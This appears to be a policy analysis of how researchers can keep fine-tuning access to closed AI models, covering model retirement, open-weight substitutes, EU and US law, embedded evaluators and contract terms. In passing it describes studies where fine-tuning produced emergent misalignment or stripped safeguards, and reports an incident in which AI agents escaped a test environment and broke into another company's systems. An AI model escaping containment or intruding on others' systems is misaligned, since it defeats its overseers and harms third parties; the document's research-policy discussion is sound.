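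The fine-tuned models from the original study, if they still exist, will stop running on January 14, 2027. After that, other teams can still use the public training examples and read the answers that the researchers saved, but they won't be able to ask the same models new questions, for example to test a later theory about why the models' behavior changed.

The finding depends less on fine-tuning access at OpenAI than the GPT-4o experiment does. Betley and colleagues saw the same effect, though weaker, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat that experiment, but they can't learn from it why the effect was stronger in GPT-4o or whether OpenAI's newer models are still vulnerable.

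OpenAI's own staff can continue to study such questions. In June 2025 they reported tracing the effect in GPT-4o to patterns in the model's internal activity, which the fine-tuning service never let outsiders see. After January, outsiders will have no ordinary way to check such a claim on the same model, even by the cruder method of fine-tuning it and asking it questions.

Researchers lost access to the model used in an earlier study much sooner. In October 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that GPT-3.5 Turbo became more willing to answer harmful requests even after training on ordinary, harmless datasets. A business using the service could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without intending to. OpenAI retired that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on September 13, 2024, about eleven months after the paper appeared. Researchers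 could still run the same test on later versions, but if the results differed, they could no longer train the old model alongside the new one to find out whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or the new model simply responded differently to training.

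## Does the record of platforms and agencies carry over to fine-tuning?

The record mostly carries over. Fine-tuning programs depend on a developer's interests much as CrowdTangle depended on Meta's, so research that must continue for years should not rely on them alone. Short model lifetimes are at least as strong a reason for this advice as the platforms' record. Neither shows that a legal mandate is the only alternative. Open-weight models, which trailed the best public closed models by roughly three to seven months in late 2026, can replace closed ones for many questions about training.

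### The argument in premises

The argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. Access that a company can end at will tends to shrink when its costs or benefits to the company change.
2. Fine-tuning programs at AI developers are access of that kind.
3. Therefore, research that must continue for years should not rest on fine-tuning programs alone.

Researchers can accept this conclusion and still use these programs, which may be all that a two-month experiment needs. The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that losing access is likely enough and disruptive enough to justify arranging a backup.

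### Does access shrink when a company's interests change?

Twitter ended free access after a sale left it short of money, and Reddit cut off Pushshift once its posts had become valuable for training AI. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes a similar pattern across social media. From about 2010, many platforms chose to build APIs and kept complete control over them, so Facebook could restrict its main API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

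Nobody has counted how many programs close, but the premise is about what companies do once the balance shifts, not how often it shifts. The bigger problem is that the premise is hard to test. After a program closes, an observer can nearly always find some cost that had risen. If a program survives, as YouTube's has, the same observer can say that its costs stayed low. The well-known cases don't provide a fair test, which would start with the shocks, such as every sale of a platform, and then check what happened to each research program they affected.

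A change in a company's interests can also widen access. In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, a safety lab, hoped to become one of those evaluators.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has also extended fine-tuning access. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that current customers could keep training both models and that hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions of them. Researchers who already fine-tuned GPT-4o there may therefore be able to continue after OpenAI's own customers have to stop, but researchers new to the service can't start.

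Companies may therefore reopen voluntary access as well as close it, depending on their interests. This is only slightly reassuring for someone planning a three-year study, since one closure can end the study even if the company later restores access.

### What fine-tuning shares with platform data

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, warned AI developers against repeating the history of social media. They pointed out that developers have more control over outsiders than platforms do, because people need an account to use the leading models and can't see the answers other users get. They also reported that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

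This control is even tighter for fine-tuning. A researcher whom X turned away could still scrape public posts, at some legal risk, but when a developer refuses to perform a training run, there are no results to collect.

Fine-tuning research also depends on a commercial product, as do other research tools. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would retire Evals, its platform for testing models. Existing tests became read-only on October 31, and the shutdown date was November 30. A safety team that had built its tests there had to move them for reasons unrelated to safety research.

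Findings can embarrass an AI developer as they embarrassed Facebook. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should have editorial freedom. But in private talks they sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Another source told Reuters that some of the information the labs consider secret can also be needed to judge a model's risk. These talks were about evaluators working inside the companies. There is no public evidence that OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to avoid bad publicity.

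Self-serve fine-tuning therefore fits the premise. A custom fixed-term arrangement might not, if the contract stops the developer from ending it early.

### Differences that affect durability

AI developers may gain more from outside research than platforms did. A study of misinformation on Facebook mostly exposed the company to criticism, whereas a study that finds a weakness in a model can help its developer fix it. Longpre and colleagues list outside research that found ways to remove safeguards through developers' own fine-tuning services. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks.

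This should make access last longer, but mainly for a few chosen evaluators. A developer can get much of the benefit by inviting four trusted organizations and turning away everyone else. It can also read what outsiders learn from a competitor's model without offering any access itself.

The need for computing power makes fine-tuning access less likely to last. A platform can answer a data request by copying records it already stores, but a developer has to do new computing for each fine-tuning job. Customers pay for fine-tuning, but the developer could use the same computers for a more profitable product. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a group that studies AI trends, reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The pressure to reassign computers is greatest for a large commercial service, while a program for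 a hundred research teams would use little capacity.

Models also change faster than archives do. A post from 2021 is the same in 2026 unless somebody has deleted it. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, listed 18 models and model names for shutdown on July 23, 2026. Two of them were versions dated October 6, 2025, less than ten months earlier. Longpre and colleagues had asked for continual access to a model that doesn't change or disappear.

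A fine-tuning program could therefore run for ten years and still be of little use to a team that needs the same model for three years. Model replacement is less of a problem for a team studying how the newest models respond to training, as long as the developer opens those models to fine-tuning. OpenAI never offered public fine-tuning for GPT-5. Even a law that guaranteed fine-tuning would not make replication easier if developers could still retire any model.

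Platforms worried that researchers would leak personal data. Developers have a different reason to restrict access, because fine-tuning can turn the model itself into a tool for harm. Charnock and colleagues add that a team's training data could help attackers if it leaked. Concern about misuse grows as models become more capable, so even a developer that values outside research may narrow access.

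The concern is a better reason to vet researchers than to exclude them all. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that switch off automatically, and records of what each evaluator did. The concern also weakens once an open-weight model matches the closed model's capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that anyone with a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Closing a fine-tuning service then prevents little of the misuse that depends on removing refusals, unless the closed model can do something the open one can't.

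Given these differences, broad access to fine-tuning seems less durable than access to platform data, while access for a small group of evaluators seems more durable.

### When a backup is worth its cost

The premises don't support the conclusion for every project. Suppose a three-year study is worth $1 million to its funders and depends entirely on one fine-tuning service. For $150,000, the team could run parallel experiments on another model, which would save half the study's value if the service closed.

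| Yearly risk of losing access | Chance of losing it within three years | Expected value saved by the backup | Worth $150,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | $71,000 | No |
| 11% | 30% | $148,000 | About even |
| 20% | 49% | $244,000 | Yes |

The team only needs to know whether the risk is above about 11% a year. The platforms' record can't show this because it gives no failure rate. The short lifespans of retired models are more helpful. They suggest that a team that needs one particular model for three years faces a risk well above 11% a year, even allowing for models that are still running. The risk is lower for a team that can switch models.

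Researchers who are testing whether a particular closed model keeps its safeguards after fine-tuning cannot switch to another model if they lose access. It is sensible for them to finish the experiments early and save the outputs, or to state in the grant application that they accept the risk of losing access.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

AISI calls open-weight models a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate. But they perform worse than the best closed models, by an amount that depends on the test.

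*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a public closed model first reached an open model's current score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates for different skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag behind closed models |
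|---|---|---|
| Overall score, best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Overall score, best US open model, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Overall score, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
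| Cyber skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the most capable systems is probably larger. A lab with little computing power is also further behind than the table shows. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

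The lag also grows if a team keeps the same model so that its results stay comparable. A team that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 and uses it for three years will, in December 2029, be working with a model that matches the closed models of September 2026. It can repeat its main experiments on newer open models, but then it has to check whether a different result comes from the method or the model.

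For research on how training works in general, a lag of a few months often matters little. Open weights can be better than a fine-tuning service, because they let researchers see the model's internal activity. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used four open-weight language models to test how well an auditor could detect lies. They varied how much of each model's internal activity the auditor saw and found that seeing one layer made the crucial difference.

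It is unclear whether such findings apply to closed models. *Position* (2025), which argues that developers should have to release small open versions of their largest models, cites work in which safety methods designed on small models transferred to larger ones. In the emergent misalignment experiments, however, the effect appeared in both Qwen and GPT-4o but was weaker in Qwen, the open model. Researchers who test an open model may therefore find a real problem but misjudge its size in closed models.

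Models with similar scores on a capability test may have had different safety training. Two models can write equally good code and respond very differently to fine-tuning on a few thousand harmful examples. Researchers therefore can't use open-weight models to learn how well a particular developer's safeguards hold up in a product that millions of people use.

They also reveal little about how a developer trains and uses its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Tests of the finished model would come too late to catch those risks. Most open models don't solve this problem, because their developers publish too little about the training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full description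 of training data that the open-source definition requires.

The future supply of open weights isn't certain. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning them in 2026 and decided against it. A later ban could stop new releases or make it illegal to use existing ones.

### Will only a mandate do?

Developers' recent voluntary agreements are the best argument against critics of voluntary access who would say that only a legal duty can make research on closed models dependable.

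On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, after Anthropic made a similar promise. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations about nine weeks later, on November 16, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By then, the EU's legal route to internal platform data had gone four years without a reported approval. The comparison somewhat favors OpenAI, because it chose its four partners, while a regulator has to judge every applicant by the same criteria.

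Voluntary access can also be more flexible than a statute. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the task, they can see source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it. A statute that listed these materials in advance would probably have missed some, while a company can quickly grant access to anything it left out.

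Cooperation on technical detail is the strongest argument for voluntary access. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its staff fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR (2025) reviewed their methods and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its safety advisory group. A company that hands over data only under a court order is unlikely to discuss unfinished methods so openly.

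But OpenAI limited that review to recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. This excluded questions that needed months of work, even important ones.

The new agreements have similar limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which gives readers at least a hint of what is missing.

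NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, but still welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. However, a company that starts a program voluntarily can also decline to renew it, which is a weakness for long research projects. None of these agreements gives universities a fine-tuning service they can apply to, either.

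A company may allow outside researchers little access even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The incident increased both the need for outside scrutiny and OpenAI's incentive to limit it.

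AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, is an attempt to fix such problems without a law. Under its conditions, companies would use several organizations, let evaluators keep full editorial control and never make payment depend on the findings. A company could still accept all of these conditions and drop them a year later.

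Better privacy technology still leaves companies able to refuse research. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and a British government institute supplied test questions, with software designed to hide each side's material from the other. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in and ran questions through it without training it. Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy and trade secrets as conclusive reasons to refuse. However, they note that the model's owner could still reject any research question, and they suggest legislation as a backstop for important research that an owner would decline.

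Research access can last without a legal mandate. YODA has voluntarily shared drug trial data for more than a decade, and people who have downloaded open-weight models can keep using them even if the developer has no duty to provide access. Mandates also don't guarantee prompt access. US education researchers waited 18 months for anyone to process an application, despite a legal duty to provide access. A mandate is most useful where a developer doesn't want a question studied and nobody else has the model.

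Not every study needs the deepest access. Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and more computing power improved estimates of a model's fairness more than access to its internal activity did, but that internal access was decisive for catching a developer who submitted false answers. Both results come from small models that the researchers trained themselves, so they may not hold for large ones. The study did not include fine-tuning among the kinds of access it compared. Extra queries are a poor replacement for fine-tuning, because studying how training changes a closed model requires someone to train it.

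## What could make fine-tuning access last?

A fixed-term contract is the best protection researchers could get soon, because no law in force in early December 2026 clearly gives them a right to fine-tune a closed model. EU law comes closest. The European Commission can demand deep access to AI models, possibly including fine-tuning, but only for its own evaluations. From January 2027, researchers will be able to request data about ChatGPT, but this right probably doesn't cover training a model.

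### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has four months to comply, or "by January 2027" according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Article 40, which requires sharing data with researchers, will apply to OpenAI from then. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their designations in court, and OpenAI could do the same.

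The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a question. It is less clear whether the designation covers answers that involve no search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users. The Commission doesn't appear to have separated search from chat. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, so it may exclude ChatGPT's chat function too. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as one.

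Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue for a broader reading, in which a chatbot that answers from what it learned in training meets the same need as a search engine, even if it never goes online. They add that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks, make the service partly an online platform. The Commission has not gone that far. Agence Europe reported in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* that, before the designation, the Commission said large AI models could fall under the Act if a company built them into an already designated service.

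None of these readings clearly covers the service that researchers used for fine-tuning. OpenAI sold fine-tuning to software developers through its API, which is a separate product from ChatGPT.

### Could "data" include fine-tuning?

Even for ChatGPT, Article 40 is a poor fit for fine-tuning. It entitles vetted researchers, those a national regulator has approved, to "data". The preceding paragraph of Article 40 requires companies to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms, but only to regulators (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022). The Commission can also order a company to give it access to its algorithms, according to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*. EU lawmakers therefore seem to have distinguished access to data from access to algorithms, and to have reserved the latter for regulators.

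The detailed rules from the European Commission point the same way. None of their examples of data mentions AI models or training.

A researcher could still argue that a model's weights count as data under the Act, because weights are stored numbers, the Act never defines "data", and the rules acknowledge that the kinds of data researchers may request can change. If a regulator requires researchers to work in a secure computing environment, it must also check that the environment has enough computing power for their project.

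These arguments might support a request to examine existing weights. But someone who asks for fine-tuning wants OpenAI to make a new model, and OpenAI could object that it doesn't have the data or that granting the request would endanger the security of its service. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on this, but a team would be unwise to plan a study that depends on winning this argument.

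Article 40 could give researchers material that fine-tuning access never did. Suppose OpenAI updates ChatGPT shortly before an election and a researcher suspects that its answers about voting have become less accurate. The researcher could ask for the results of OpenAI's pre-release tests. Access to public data may be less useful for ChatGPT than for X, because a post on X looks the same to everyone, while ChatGPT writes each answer for one user. The Act leaves it unclear how many of these answers count as publicly accessible.

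Applications for internal data will go to Coimisiún na Meán. Under its usual deadline, a researcher who applied in the first week of January 2027 might get an answer around the end of April, more than three months after OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch had probably only applied for access by then, since regulators had apparently approved no one by mid-September.

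### Who gets access under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, a separate EU law, deals with models directly. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, one usable for many different tasks, to check whether its developer is following the law or investigate systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, the start date given in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

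This power probably extends to fine-tuning. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, a draft of the procedural rules would let the Commission demand, among other things, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and access to "inspect and modify". Fine-tuning is a way of modifying a model. The regulation on EUR-Lex also refers to "further appropriate technical means and tools", which seems broad enough to include fine-tuning.

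Article 92 addresses the main weakness of voluntary access, because a developer can't escape an evaluation by closing a product. But it doesn't create a research program. A professor appointed by the Commission would work on the Commission's questions, and one who wants to test a different theory has no right to apply. The Commission also needs enough skilled staff to run evaluations, and the halt at the US education statistics center shows that a legal duty achieves little without them.

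Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused.

Companies that follow the safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless the companies can show that it is about as safe as one they have already assessed. The access covers the most capable version on the market, any written reasoning it produces before it answers, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies publish criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to punish evaluators for their tests or findings,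 as long as the evaluators follow basic rules, such as not endangering public safety through their use of the access.

A university could apply under such criteria, but the developer decides, and the promise doesn't mention fine-tuning. Access to a version with few safeguards can replace fine-tuning in some studies. Researchers can use it to see what a model would do if someone removed its refusals, but not to find out how training on 6,000 examples of insecure code changes the model's behavior on other tasks.

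### American laws and an unused British power

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. The report must say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators access, so a developer can comply by reporting that none took part.

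New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't give outside researchers access to the models. Both laws could help researchers indirectly by showing which risks developers say they have tested for.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, although none had become law by December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by Transformer, a news site. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would all set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators might well be able to fine-tune the companies'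 models. The main provisions that Transformer describes don't include access for university researchers.

Britain has instead created an enabling power, which lets a minister impose a duty later without a new act of Parliament. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to make regulations requiring online services to give independent researchers information about online safety. Ministers had not used the power by early December 2026, so researchers still couldn't demand information under it.

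An enabling power saves time once a government wants to act. Companies may also open programs in advance because of it, as Google did in Europe before the EU duty applied. But a minister can leave the power unused indefinitely, and researchers can't plan around deadlines and appeal rights that haven't been written. A similar power for AI would have to mention training explicitly, since the British power covers only information.

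| Law or proposal | Who gets access | Does it cover fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, internal data | Researchers whom a regulator approves | Probably not |
| Digital Services Act, public data | Researchers independent of commercial interests | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Probably, if the Commission asks for it |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators whom the developer selects | Not mentioned |
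| California's SB 53 | Nobody, but the state and the public get reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, but the state and the public get reports | No |
| Bills in Congress | Mainly government evaluators | Possibly |
| UK enabling power | Independent researchers, if a minister makes the rules | No |

### The proposal for structured access

Developers could give researchers more access without waiting for a law. Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager set out one plan in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). Structured access lets outsiders work with a model through a controlled channel without receiving a copy of it. Bucknall and Trager classified the kinds of access that safety researchers use, counted how often published studies had relied on each, and interviewed researchers. They found that too little access often limited research, and that the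 access researchers needed differed greatly between fields.

They recommended research APIs, which would give approved researchers more access than ordinary customers get, but only as much as a given study requires. For example, a team testing a model's answers for bias may need only queries, while one studying the effects of training needs fine-tuning. This addresses the developer's security concern better than a service open to every customer, because the developer knows who is training what.

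No major developer appears to offer universities in general a research API of this kind, with fine-tuning and guaranteed access to older versions. OpenAI's commercial service offered fine-tuning for a while, so researchers may have felt less need for a separate program. In some respects, OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators provide deeper access than Bucknall and Trager asked for, but to far fewer people and for only weeks or months. A research API would also be voluntary, so a developer could still close it when its interests changed.

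### Fixed terms and retired models

A fixed-term contract would help protect access if a company's interests changed. Selling a company doesn't normally cancel its contracts, so a new owner couldn't cut off researchers' access, as Musk did at Twitter, without paying for the breach.

But someone has to persuade the developer to sign. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that platforms have large, well-funded legal teams, while those of universities are small and fragmented. AI developers probably have the same advantage over universities. A group of universities could negotiate one standard agreement, which would spread the legal costs and give the developer more to lose by refusing.

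A long notice period is easier to get than a fixed term because the developer can still end access. Twelve months' notice would have let most OpenAI customers finish a set of experiments, but it wouldn't have been enough to finish a multi-year study that was still in its first year.

Neither promise helps if the developer retires the model, so the developer also has to keep old versions available. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This prevents permanent loss, but outsiders can't use a stored model until somebody runs it.

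Researchers could still do their work if a developer loaded a retired model for only two weeks every six months and let approved teams train and test it then. Those four weeks a year would take about 8% of the computing time needed to run the model permanently on the same machines, leaving the rest for newer products. Researchers would have to plan their experiments around these dates, and the developer would have to keep its old training software working. OpenAI has already kept one model, Codex, running for a time just for researchers.

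### Outside hosts and funders

An independent organization could decide who gets access, as Yale's YODA project does for data from drug trials. This would stop a developer from turning away a critic, although the developer could still withdraw the model.

Researchers' access would be more secure if the outside organization also held the weights, because the research copy would keep running if the developer closed its own service. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project based at Northeastern University, already runs large open-weight models that researchers can experiment on remotely. Developers of closed models have good reason to hesitate, because the weights are very valuable to competitors and every extra copy gives thieves another target. They might agree more readily for a model that is two or three years old. The host would also need steady funding, because otherwise researchers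 would still depend on a fragile provider.

Funders can put pressure on developers by paying only for studies with written access terms, but such pressure works only if the company wants the money or the good reputation that comes with it. Social Science One's funders set Facebook a deadline and then withdrew, and the researchers still didn't get all the data they had expected. Governments that buy AI services in bulk have more influence and could make research access a condition of a contract.

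A strict funding rule could also shut out the researchers with the fewest resources. Pierri and colleagues describe a circular problem in Europe, where researchers often need data access to win a grant but need a grant to complete the access application. If funders required a signed agreement before considering a proposal, only well-connected teams could apply. Funders could avoid this by awarding the grant first, on condition that the team signs an agreement within six months, and by paying for the legal work.

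### Protection for good-faith research

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer agrees not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and disclose weaknesses responsibly. Under a technical safe harbor, it agrees not to suspend their accounts for this work. Because a developer can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted organizations could vouch for researchers, or that developers could offer a fair way to appeal a suspension.

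Fine-tuning researchers need this more than most researchers do, since they may have to upload thousands of harmful examples to study their effect on a model. An automatic filter could reject the file or block the account. The EU Code of Practice now contains a similar promise, but it covers only evaluators whom a developer has admitted under the Code.

A safe harbor prevents retaliation and requires little of the developer. But it doesn't oblige the developer to offer fine-tuning, so OpenAI could have adopted one in full and still closed its service in May 2026.

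### Terms for a three-year study

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a developer's safeguards are getting harder to remove by fine-tuning. It will fine-tune one model, Model A, throughout the study and compare it with each new flagship model. Other teams should be able to check the results for a year afterwards.

The team expects to do 300 training runs a year for three years and to reserve 50 for the checks, 950 in all. At an assumed price of $200 a run, the training costs $190,000. The team could propose these terms:

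| Draft term | What could supply it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps one fixed version of Model A open to training and queries for 48 months. | A fixed-term contract and a promise to keep retired models | The developer goes bankrupt |
| The price stays at $200 a run, and each run finishes within five working days. | The contract, with the funder paying | The developer misses the deadline when computing power is scarce |
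| The team may train each new flagship model within 90 days of its release. | The contract, or a research API | The developer stops releasing its best models |
| If the developer rejects a training file as too dangerous, an outside panel reviews the decision within 15 working days. | An independent organization like YODA | The panel lacks staff or expertise |
| The developer won't sue the team or suspend its accounts for work that follows the agreed security rules. | A safe harbor | The two sides disagree about whether the team followed the rules |
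| The developer has 30 days to point out trade secrets or dangerous details, but it can't block findings. | The contract, with the funder insisting on it | A dispute over what counts as a secret delays publication |
| A developer that ends access early gives six months' notice and pays damages. | The contract | The damages are too low to change its decision |

The first term is the most ambitious, since none of the retired models compared earlier stayed available for 48 months. No law in the table of laws and proposals would require it. The AI Act could give the Commission's experts access to Model A while it was in use, and the Code's promise about outside evaluators covers only versions still on the market.

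The amount of damages matters because leaving may become more profitable for the developer. Suppose that after the first year it could earn an extra $150,000 a year by using the same computers for something else. With two years of regular training left, it would gain $300,000 by leaving. Damages of $100,000 would still leave it $200,000 better off, so they would have to exceed $300,000 to make staying the better choice. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce damages far above the likely loss, but $300,000 would be easy to defend if the study were worth $1 million to its funders.

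A developer that receives $190,000 for the training may not want to risk paying more than $300,000 if it stops providing access. The team could make the offer more attractive by accepting scheduled rather than continuous access to Model A, or by giving up the right to train every new flagship model. If the developer still refuses the 48-month term, the team would do better to run all its experiments on Model A in the first few months, save every answer, and repeat the main experiments on an open-weight model that other teams can download.
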